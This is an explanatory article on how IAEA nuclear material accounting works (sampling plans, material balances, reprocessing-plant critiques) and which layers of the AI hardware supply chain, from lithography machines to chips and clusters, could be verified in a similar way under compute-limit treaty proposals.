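# Which layers of the AI hardware stack can be verified the way nuclear material is counted

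## How is nuclear material counted, and what is there to count in AI hardware?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that countries do not divert civil uranium and plutonium to weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Much of the work resembles bookkeeping. A country reports what it holds, and inspectors visit to check whether the material is there, counting objects where they can and measuring the rest. Some researchers think a future agreement on AI could borrow this method, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which, like uranium, are physical things that somebody has to make, ship and store.

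*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons why inspectors track uranium and plutonium more closely than bomb designs. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and the material is rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track. Advanced AI chips are also scarce and hard to make. But a chip in a crate emits nothing that a detector at the factory gate could pick up, so counting chips would have to rely more on paperwork, labels and seals.

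### The safeguards cycle

The cycle starts with a state's initial report of all the nuclear material covered by its safeguards agreement. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). The state and the agency also agree on "material balance areas", which are accounting zones drawn so that the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary. Most facilities form a single zone, though a large reprocessing plant may need several.

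The operator keeps a ledger for each zone and records material in batches. A batch may be one fuel assembly or a quantity of powder described by a single set of measurements. When a batch enters or leaves the zone, the operator records it and the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report. They do the same when nuclear reactions change the material inside the zone, since a reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium. Moving a batch within the zone requires no report.

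The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, listing every batch present. The state then sends a material balance report that compares this list with the accounting records. Any difference between the recorded stock and the stock the operator finds is called material unaccounted for (MUF).

Inspectors check each of these steps independently. They audit the ledger, compare it with the operating records and the state's reports, and then count, weigh, sample or scan the material itself. An operating record such as a chart showing that a reactor ran without a break supports the operator's statement that nobody changed the fuel during that time, as the IAEA explained in its Bulletin in 1980.

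According to the current edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), full safeguards procedures start once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so they do not cover mining and ore processing. They end when the agency determines that the material is gone, too dilute to use or practically beyond recovery. A regime for AI hardware would also have to choose where to start, because ordinary silicon goes into almost every electronic product.

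This auditing tests whether a declaration is correct about what it lists. Completeness, meaning whether the declaration lists everything, is a separate question, and Iraq's hidden weapons programme showed in 1991 how poorly a system could check for it.

### Counting assemblies and measuring powder

How inspectors work at a site depends on the form of the material. The IAEA distinguishes item form, meaning individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies or drums, from bulk form, meaning loose liquid, gas or powder. Bulk form also includes large numbers of small units that are not individually identified, such as the fuel pellets the IAEA glossary gives as an example. Pellets are solid and can be counted, but they are treated as bulk because the records don't identify each one. Whether something is an item therefore depends partly on what the operator chooses to record, which matters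 for objects as small and numerous as pieces of silicon.

A light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, is the easy case for item accountancy. Its fuel consists of pellets in sealed metal tubes, which the manufacturer bundles into large assemblies that stay intact for years. In the routine the IAEA described in 1980, inspectors counted the fresh assemblies in storage before refuelling and compared their serial numbers with independent data. After refuelling, while the reactor vessel was still open, they counted the assemblies in the core. Then they sealed the closed vessel, or aimed a camera at it that took pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to open it. The core was normally opened no more than once a year, so one seal could cover a lot of fuel for a long time. Inspectors also used cameras over the spent-fuel pond to detect the massive shielded casks that anyone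 would realistically need to remove the fuel.

At such a facility MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. But someone can replace a real assembly with a dummy without changing the count, and in many designs can also remove single fuel pins from an assembly that still looks whole. Inspectors therefore measure radiation as well as counting items.

Counting also gets harder as items get smaller and more numerous. Candu-type reactors refuel while they run and use many small fuel bundles. In 1980 the agency expected each of their ponds to hold several tens of thousands of bundles, stacked so that some hid others, sometimes in murky water. It relied on cameras to show that no unreported change had occurred, and today it also has detectors that count each bundle as it moves from the reactor to the pond. AI chips are more like these bundles than like the large fuel assemblies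 of a light-water reactor.

Bulk facilities are plants where material changes form. An enrichment plant takes in uranium as a gas and raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A fuel fabrication plant turns enriched uranium into powder, presses it into pellets and loads them into rods. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. The operator has to measure what goes in, what comes out and what remains. Every measurement has some error, and some material always stays behind in pipes and filters. Non-zero material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore normal in these plants, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain it.

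This difference affects how much work inspections take. A fabrication plant in 1980 might hold a hundred tonnes or more of uranium as powder, pellets, rods, rejects and scrap, and it usually stopped production for about three days to take its inventory. The agency spent 50 to 70 person-days a year at a plant handling low-enriched uranium, compared with 10 to 15 at a light-water reactor. Reprocessing plants needed even more inspection. Operators had to rely on reactor calculations for the plutonium content of arriving fuel until they dissolved the fuel and could measure it, so the agency concluded that it needed inspectors on site continuously.

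Fabrication plants are also where bulk material turns into items, and in 1980 the agency found that its checks there were least certain for finished assemblies. An assembly is easy to count, but its contents are hard to check because the outer rods block access to the inner ones. Inspectors could measure single rods accurately at the station where workers filled them, but to rely on those measurements for the finished assembly, they would have needed to watch the rods all the way there. Chipmaking has a similar step, when a factory seals bare silicon inside a package.

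### How much, how fast and how surely

Inspectors cannot look at everything all the time, so the IAEA plans its visits around a few defined quantities. One is the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The SQ is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, the agency counts only the uranium-235, and the SQ is 25 kg if the uranium is highly enriched (20 per cent or more uranium-235) and 75 kg if it is less enriched. In reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235, 75 kg corresponds to nearly two tonnes of uranium.

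Detection time is the time available to notice a diversion before the material can be used for a forbidden purpose. It is based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the state has already built all the workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and prepared the rest of the bomb. They leave out transport to the workshop and final assembly.

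The table lists the current IAEA values beside the agency's goals for timely detection as reported in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) by Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Longer goals could apply in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2005) |
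|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or pure compounds | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group of technical experts proposed these numbers to the IAEA in 1977 for planning and evaluating inspections. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, and they have changed little since.

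Cochran thinks several of them are wrong. Cochran repeats an earlier argument that the SQs for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which would put plutonium at around 1 kg, and adds that a one-month goal makes little sense for metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. That conversion time looks realistic, since by Cochran's reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even the agency's own goals required.

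Much of the disagreement over the size of an SQ is about who is building the bomb. Cochran's estimates range from 1 kg of plutonium, for a highly capable state seeking a small explosion, to 6 kg, for a beginner seeking one roughly the size of Hiroshima's. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg seems reasonable for the beginner, allowing for waste. Any threshold for computing power would probably cause similar disputes, since the number of chips needed for a dangerous system also depends on the skill of the people using them.

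Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion of a given size if one has happened. In 1980 the agency usually sought 90 per cent or more, and most often 95. It now sets performance targets in a separate plan for each state, and the effort can be much lighter where the material is less sensitive. For fresh fuel, the glossary gives the example of counting the items and doing a check with a 50 per cent chance of finding a "gross defect", meaning an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing. Inspectors can reach such figures by sampling at random instead of opening every container.

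A verified count can become wrong once the inspector leaves. Inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means unbroken assurance that nobody has moved or altered an item since the last check. Some seals are simple one-use devices with unique markings, while others run on batteries and log every opening. An inspector has to examine the container and the wire or cable as well as the seal, because a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the box. Continuity of knowledge saves inspectors the work of verifying the material again. A broken seal or a failed camera does not prove theft, but it means somebody has to go back and do that work.

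### From lithography machine to model weights

The production of an AI system also runs through a chain of stages, beginning with the lithography machine. This machine prints circuit patterns by projecting the image of a patterned plate onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. ASML also makes machines for coarser patterns, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. An extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus and costs well over 100 million dollars. It is production equipment, so it stays in the factory and prints for years.

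Modern chip factories, or fabs, build circuits on discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across and which they buy blank from specialists such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan. This takes around three months, as the fab coats, exposes and etches each wafer repeatedly to add one layer on top of another. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly to other companies' designs. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced fabs, and SMIC is China's leading chipmaker.

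A finished wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular circuit, each called a die. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022 and now a common yardstick for computing capacity, has a large die of about 814 square millimetres, so roughly sixty fit on a wafer. The manufacturer tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and discards the faulty ones. The number of good dies varies from wafer to wafer, so an inspector who knew exactly how many wafers went into the fab would still not know exactly how many working dies should come out. In that respect a fab resembles a bulk plant, although everything in it is solid and discrete.

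The die next goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it on a base with fine wiring, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC does much of the packaging. The packaged unit is what people usually mean by an AI chip. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei design the chips that carry their names but usually don't manufacture them. An H100 contains one processor die and Nvidia's later B200 contains two, so converting a count of dies into a count of chips requires knowing which product the dies went into.

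Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, together with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, and Nvidia's newer systems join 72 chips in a single cabinet. A technician can open a server and take chips out, much as an operator can pull pins from a fuel assembly, so a cabinet that looks intact may be missing chips.

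A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to work on one task together. A few technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, own or use the largest clusters. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

Training produces the model weights, the file of numbers a computer needs to run the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one disk drive. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

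An inspector could at least try to follow silicon from wafers to dies, packages and servers, but not from a cluster to the weights trained on it. A training run leaves every chip in place, and the cluster can start on another model the next day. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, which the IAEA calls misuse. A state can place undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, let it turn partly into plutonium and remove it, while every declared fuel assembly stays in place. Counting assemblies would not reveal this, just as counting chips would not reveal a forbidden training run. Weights also pose a problem with no nuclear equivalent, because anyone with access can copy the file and leave the original where it was.

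As of early December 2026, none of these things is counted under any treaty. Governments are discussing guardrails, and the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued afterwards that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores what Washington and Beijing might verify together. The nearest existing practice is the enforcement of US export controls on advanced chips. Large-scale smuggling undermines those controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips* from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The proposed Chip Security Act, still under negotiation in Congress, would go some way towards item accountancy, because one option in the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*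 (Rehman, 2026) is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" of exported chips at their approved destination.

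## How sure can an inspector be that nothing is missing?

Even a clean inspection leaves some chance that material is missing, and inspectors can calculate that chance. For separate items it depends mostly on how many they measure, and for loose material on how accurate the measurements are.

### Choosing how many items to measure

Suppose a store holds N sealed items of about the same size, and the state has replaced D of them with dummies. D is the smallest number of items that together contain one significant quantity (SQ), which inspectors calculate by dividing the SQ by the content of an average item and rounding up. They then measure n items chosen at random, and the inspection fails if any of them is a dummy.

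The chance that any particular dummy ends up in the sample is n/N, so the chance that it escapes is 1 − n/N. If each dummy escapes or gets caught independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is

b = (1 − n/N)^D

Here b is the chance of missing the diversion, and 1 − b is the detection probability. Inspectors decide first how large a b they can accept, then solve for the number of measurements:

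n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training module, applies this to a power plant with 100 assemblies of low-enriched fuel. Each assembly contains 5.2 kg of uranium-235 and the SQ is 75 kg, so a state would need 14.4 assemblies for one SQ, which rounds up to D = 15. The target is a 50 per cent chance of detection, so b is 0.5. The fifteenth root of 0.5 is about 0.955, which makes n about 4.5. Inspectors would therefore count all 100 assemblies and measure five chosen at random.

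Five measurements are enough because the state has to falsify 15 assemblies to obtain one SQ, and the inspectors need to find only one of them. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent in the same store takes 15 measurements, and 95 per cent takes 19. Geist lists 90 per cent as the requirement for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50 per cent for less enriched material, and 20 per cent for checking seals on that less enriched material.

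The number of items in the store matters less than the share a diverter would have to take. When D is large, n is roughly N/D multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1/b, or about three times N/D for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If a store holds a million small items and a diverter would have to take 10,000 of them to get one SQ, inspectors would need only about 300 measurements. If a store holds 100 items that each contain a full SQ, D is 1 and they would need 95. Large numbers of small items are therefore easy to sample, as long as no small group of them is dangerous.

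The formula depends on several assumptions. The operator must not be able to predict or influence which items are chosen, and nobody may move items during the inspection, since a genuine item could then be measured in place of a missing one. The items also have to be similar, so the IAEA sorts material into groups with similar physical and chemical properties, called strata, and samples each group separately. N has to be the true number of items in the store, which is why inspectors count every item even when they measure only a few. The measurement also has to detect every dummy it is used on.

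The assumption of independence is also slightly wrong, because each item the inspector picks leaves fewer to choose from. An exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For the 100 assemblies, it gives five measurements a 56 per cent chance of success, compared with 54 per cent under the simple formula. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the IAEA's formula across all the cases relevant to safeguards. The exact method always needed either the same number of measurements or up to three fewer, so using the approximation can mean a few extra measurements but does not reduce assurance.

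### Gross, partial and bias defects

A state that expects inspectors to look for dummies might instead take a little material from many items. The IAEA calls any difference between an item's declared and actual contents a defect, and Geist matches three sizes of defect to three kinds of measurement.

| Defect | State of the item | How inspectors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the material is missing | A radiation measurement that shows whether nuclear material is present |
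| Partial | Some of the material is missing | A radiation measurement of the amount, accurate to about 10 per cent |
| Bias | A small fraction is missing | Laboratory analysis of a sample, accurate to better than 1 per cent |

A state that takes less from each item must tamper with more items to divert the same total, so inspectors need fewer of the accurate measurements that detect small losses. In Geist's example, a plant handling low-enriched uranium has 200 items of 5 kg each. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, the formula requires ten measurements, which the IAEA's software divides into six checks for gross defects, three for partial defects and one for bias defects. A single laboratory analysis can be enough because a state that skimmed 75 kg evenly would have to remove 7.5 per cent of every item, so any item the inspector sent to the laboratory would be short.

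Laboratory analysis requires a small sample of the material, so inspectors cannot use it on a sealed fuel assembly. At reactors they typically check only for gross defects. The Los Alamos example assumes that a diverter would swap whole assemblies for dummies, so it does not cover the removal of individual fuel pins. Someone who took half the pins from each assembly would have to open 29 assemblies to collect 75 kg, and all 29 would pass a test that checks only whether uranium is present.

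Even a suitable instrument can miss a defect because of measurement error. Burr (2016) includes this error when calculating the chance that an inspection misses a falsification. For each number of falsified items the sample might contain, Burr multiplies the chance of drawing that number by the chance that none of them triggers an alarm, then adds the results. An alarm usually requires the operator's and inspector's figures to differ by about three standard deviations of their normal disagreement. An empty dummy will easily produce a difference that large, but an item missing only a little material may not.

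### Balancing loose material

For powders and solutions, inspectors rely on the fact that nuclear material does not appear or vanish, apart from nuclear changes that they can calculate. Over any period, the material unaccounted for is

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Each of the four terms has an error. To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, for example, an operator measures the volume of liquid, takes a sample and has a laboratory analyse it. The volume may be slightly wrong, the sample may not represent the whole tank, and the analysis has its own error.

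If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing)

The square root, σ, is the standard error of MUF. Random errors partly cancel over many batches, but systematic errors do not, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time. The total error therefore tends to grow with the amount of material that passes through the plant.

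An IAEA manual (1982) distinguishes such errors from mistakes, in which somebody reports a different number from the one they measured. The standard error covers only the first. To catch mistakes and deliberate falsification, inspectors repeat some of the operator's measurements and look for single large differences and for smaller ones that consistently go in the same direction.

A loss must be about 3.3 standard errors for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it while keeping false alarms to 5 per cent. When nothing is missing, repeated values of MUF would form a bell curve around zero with a standard error of σ. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever MUF exceeds 1.645σ, they will have a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A real loss moves the whole curve up by the amount lost. A loss of exactly 1.645σ would centre the curve on the alarm threshold, so inspectors would miss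 it half the time. They will detect a loss 95 per cent of the time only if it moves the centre another 1.645σ above the threshold, which requires a loss of 3.29σ.

According to Cavaluzzi and Gibbs (2013), in *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison*, detecting the loss of one SQ with these probabilities requires the plant's standard error to be no larger than the SQ divided by 3.3. For plutonium, that limit is 2.42 kg.

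Lowering the alarm threshold would catch smaller losses but produce more false alarms. These interrupt production, and operators who get too many may start to ignore them or even switch the system off, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had earlier argued for accepting more false alarms. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), he drew a comparison with airport security, where most people put up with some false alarms after the attacks of September 2001.

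### A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium

Japan's Rokkasho plant was built to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that fuel is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg would pass through the plant annually. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, used these figures in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009). A measurement error of 1 per cent gives an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (SQs). If inspectors had only the annual balance, a state would have to remove 3.3 times that amount, or 264 kg, before they had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. That is enough plutonium for about 33 bombs.

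The alarm threshold in this example is about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm depends on the loss as follows.

| Plutonium missing over the year | Number of SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

An alarm is hardly more likely when one SQ is missing than when nothing is. To detect such a loss reliably from the annual balance, the plant would have to reduce its overall error to about 0.03 per cent of what it processes.

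Losses are hardest to detect at large plants that handle plutonium, and easier at smaller plants or with less sensitive materials. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs modelled a reprocessing plant that takes inventory every six months, and found that it could meet the 2.42 kg limit while processing up to about 98 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In their model, a plant making low-enriched uranium fuel could detect the loss of one SQ while handling up to about 1,140 tonnes a year, well above the average of 728 tonnes for real plants. The larger SQ for low-enriched uranium helps a great deal.

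### Miller's critique and the replies

Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to Lyman, Miller put the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg, slightly less than the figure above because it corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The agency had adopted those goals only as guidelines, but Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by them, partly because weak accounting would also make theft by employees easier.

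The IAEA already knew about the gap. It had been using a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what a plant's instruments could detect. For a large reprocessing plant, the target was around 250 kg. The agency left this goal out of its revised 1991 criteria, which Lyman suggests may have served to hide how poor its detection capability was.

James Lovett, a former IAEA official, was more hopeful. In Physics and Society (1990), Lovett agreed that safeguards at reprocessing plants were not effective at the time but thought they could be, and blamed politics more than technology. Lovett considered an error of about 0.3 per cent achievable. That alone would cut the detectable annual loss to about 75 kg, still more than nine SQs. The larger gain was supposed to come from drawing up balances more often.

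#### More frequent balances

Less material passes through the plant in a shorter period, so the measurement error in kilograms is smaller. If the plant spread its 8,000 kg over 50 weeks, it would handle 160 kg a week. An error of 1 per cent would then be 1.6 kg, and inspectors could in principle detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg, ignoring the error in measuring what is inside the plant at the time.

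Slow theft is harder to catch. Someone who removed 160 grams a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks without causing a noticeable difference in any week. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but how much that helps depends on the kind of error. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel, so the standard error for the year would be about 11 kg and the smallest detectable loss would be about 37 kg. If the instrument were off by 1 per cent in the same direction every week, the error for the year would be 80 kg again.

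Statistical tests can also look for patterns over time, such as the running total of MUF climbing faster than before. Lovett cited an estimate that such methods could detect a loss of 18 kg within one week or 24 kg over a year, even with the traditional error of 1 per cent. With an error of 0.3 per cent, Lovett expected them to detect a loss of 8 kg. But more tests produce more false alarms. Fifty weekly tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would produce two or three a year.

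A large plant cannot stop every week for a full inventory, because cleaning out the equipment, measuring the contents and resolving discrepancies takes about a week. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, which estimates the stock while the plant is running, mainly from the volume and concentration of liquid in its tanks.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the use of this method at an older Japanese plant at Tokai. The IAEA began studying the method there in 1978 but did not introduce it until 1991. It made the monthly evaluation of MUF more timely, but the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors was a major problem. Some material was also in pipes, pumps and evaporators, where nobody could measure it directly.

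Such systems can also fail in mundane ways. At Rokkasho, the first accurate measurement of plutonium takes place in a tank of dissolved fuel, where instruments measure the liquid's level using the pressure in thin tubes. During testing, protective sleeves around the tubes trapped air bubbles, which made the readings wrong, and the operator had to cut the sleeves away.

The most revealing test was an accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. A pipe leading to an accounting tank broke, and liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 times the SQ, leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy ahead of the safety systems, but only in March 2005, eight months after the leak started. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, which carries out safeguards in the European Union, had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational".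 Nobody was trying to hide the loss, and a careful diverter would presumably have been harder to detect.

#### Process monitoring

Process monitoring means tracking how the plant runs by taking frequent readings, such as the level, density and temperature of the liquid in its tanks. These readings are often less accurate than accounting measurements, but they can reveal a transfer that the operator did not declare. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied the paper charts for 25 tanks by hand and used them several times to resolve discrepancies. The readings also make lying harder, since to fake a transfer at Karlsruhe the operator would have had to falsify several charts consistently.

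Cavaluzzi and Gibbs think process monitoring could solve many of the problems with physical inventories. But of the American, Russian and Chinese rules they compared, only those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a numerical target for it. The commission requires operators to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a sudden loss equivalent to 2 kg of plutonium within three or seven days, depending on the material. Without such targets elsewhere, Cavaluzzi and Gibbs could not fully quantify the costs and benefits of process monitoring. Results from Rokkasho were also disappointingly imprecise. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6 per cent for one system there, even though it measured relatively pure solutions.

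#### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras can also save inspectors some repeat measurements. Inspectors can seal tanks of plutonium solution and use cameras to watch spent fuel on its way from the storage pond to the machine that chops it up. An expert forum that Japan largely funded between 1988 and 1992 recommended using seals and cameras wherever possible, particularly in storage areas.

They are less useful in the middle of the plant, where material constantly moves through a maze of pipes, valves and pumps. Kuperman and colleagues think they complement accounting but can't replace better measurements.

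#### How far the replies succeed

The three replies have not convinced the critics. In 2005 Lyman noted that the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1 per cent, as it had been in 1990. Cochran estimated the same year that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert one SQ in about a month without detection. In 2014 Kuperman and colleagues concluded that safeguards at plants like Rokkasho still could not come close to detecting the loss of one SQ in time. They quote Johnson acknowledging in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would not be enough. Ehinger and Johnson expected the safeguards system as a whole to succeed, but the system they describe combines accounting with monitoring, seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design.

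Miller's arithmetic therefore seems sound for the annual balance, while the added measures described in the replies make a sudden large theft much harder to hide. None of these assessments, the latest from 2014, shows that those measures reach 95 per cent detection for the slow removal of one SQ from a plant of this size. The measures may well deter a state that cannot be sure what inspectors will notice, but it is hard to put a probability on that. The designers of the Rokkasho system also considered full cooperation from the state and the operator the most important factor in its success, and a state planning a diversion would be unlikely to cooperate fully.

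An alarm alone doesn't settle much either. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets for handling plutonium. Its instruments could measure that powder only to within about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg, so even if the explanation was true, the IAEA could not rule out that one SQ was missing. The operator resisted cutting the boxes open until the dispute became public. It then spent 100 million dollars cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

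### Six questions to ask about any object

Inspectors could use the same calculations for AI hardware if they know enough about the objects. The answers to six questions determine which method fits and how much assurance it can give.

1. Is it discrete? Inspectors can count separate objects without measurement error. Anything else needs a material balance, and the error usually grows with the amount processed.

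2. Is it conserved? A balance works only if the stock cannot change without a recorded transfer or a process that inspectors can calculate. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, for instance, Japan attributed 29 kg of a 206 kg plutonium discrepancy to radioactive decay. If people can make copies without leaving a record, a correct closing stock says nothing about how many copies are elsewhere.

3. Can it be identified? Inspectors need to tell a genuine item from a dummy, and one item from another. Otherwise an operator could show them the same object twice. They also need to know whether someone has removed part of the contents.

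4. How many exist? This is N in the sampling formula. A large N is manageable if a diverter would need a large share of the items.

5. How few matter? This determines D, and it requires a decision about what counts as a significant quantity. If a single item is enough to cause harm, inspectors have to check almost all of them.

6. Is the list complete? A random sample can include only items that inspectors know about. If a state has left a warehouse off its declaration, measuring every item in the declared ones will not reveal it.

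## How much computing power would be a significant quantity?

Inspectors cannot work out how many chips to check until they know how many missing chips would matter. Suppose a country declares a store of 100,000 identical chips, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. If a dangerous project would need 10,000 of the chips, the sampling formula gives a sample of 30. If it would need 1,000, the sample rises to 300, and if 16 would be enough, it rises to about 17,000. The number of chips a dangerous project would need also affects how often inspectors have to return and how small a hidden site they need to find.

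The IAEA bases the significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material on what a state needs for one bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent of the bomb. Most proposals instead limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable.

### What the proposals would ban

The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in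 a declared and monitored site. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place or share a fast enough network, so three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

In a separate explanation of these figures, MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. It therefore chose a limit below the training compute of models it considered safe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

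Two other proposals allow a thousand times more. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to stop anyone developing superintelligence for 20 years. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, aims to prevent a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. It sets the limit above the training compute of any model that existed at the time. Aguirre does not expect the limit to stop every dangerous system, and would rely on legal liability and licensing for AI that could disrupt society without being superintelligent.

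*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with a wider range of harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of human control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the proposals and lists this one as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, but the 2025 paper gives that figure only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

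| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limits on computing speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Superintelligence able to destroy humanity |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | None given | None given | Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, loss of control |
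| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP a second, licence above 10^17 | Superintelligence in the next 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP a second, reporting above 10^18 | Runaway to superintelligence |

Existing laws use similar thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. A commenter on MIRI's explanation who cited these figures thought legislators had chosen them for political feasibility rather than from an analysis of safety. *Taking control* (2023) recommended the 10^24 limit as a global cap before MIRI drafted its treaty, when that was roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT.

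### From operations to chips and days

To use any of these limits, inspectors have to convert it into a number of chips. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 per cent of the maximum. The time a run takes is then

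time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A thousand chips together do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days, while sixteen chips need about five years.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
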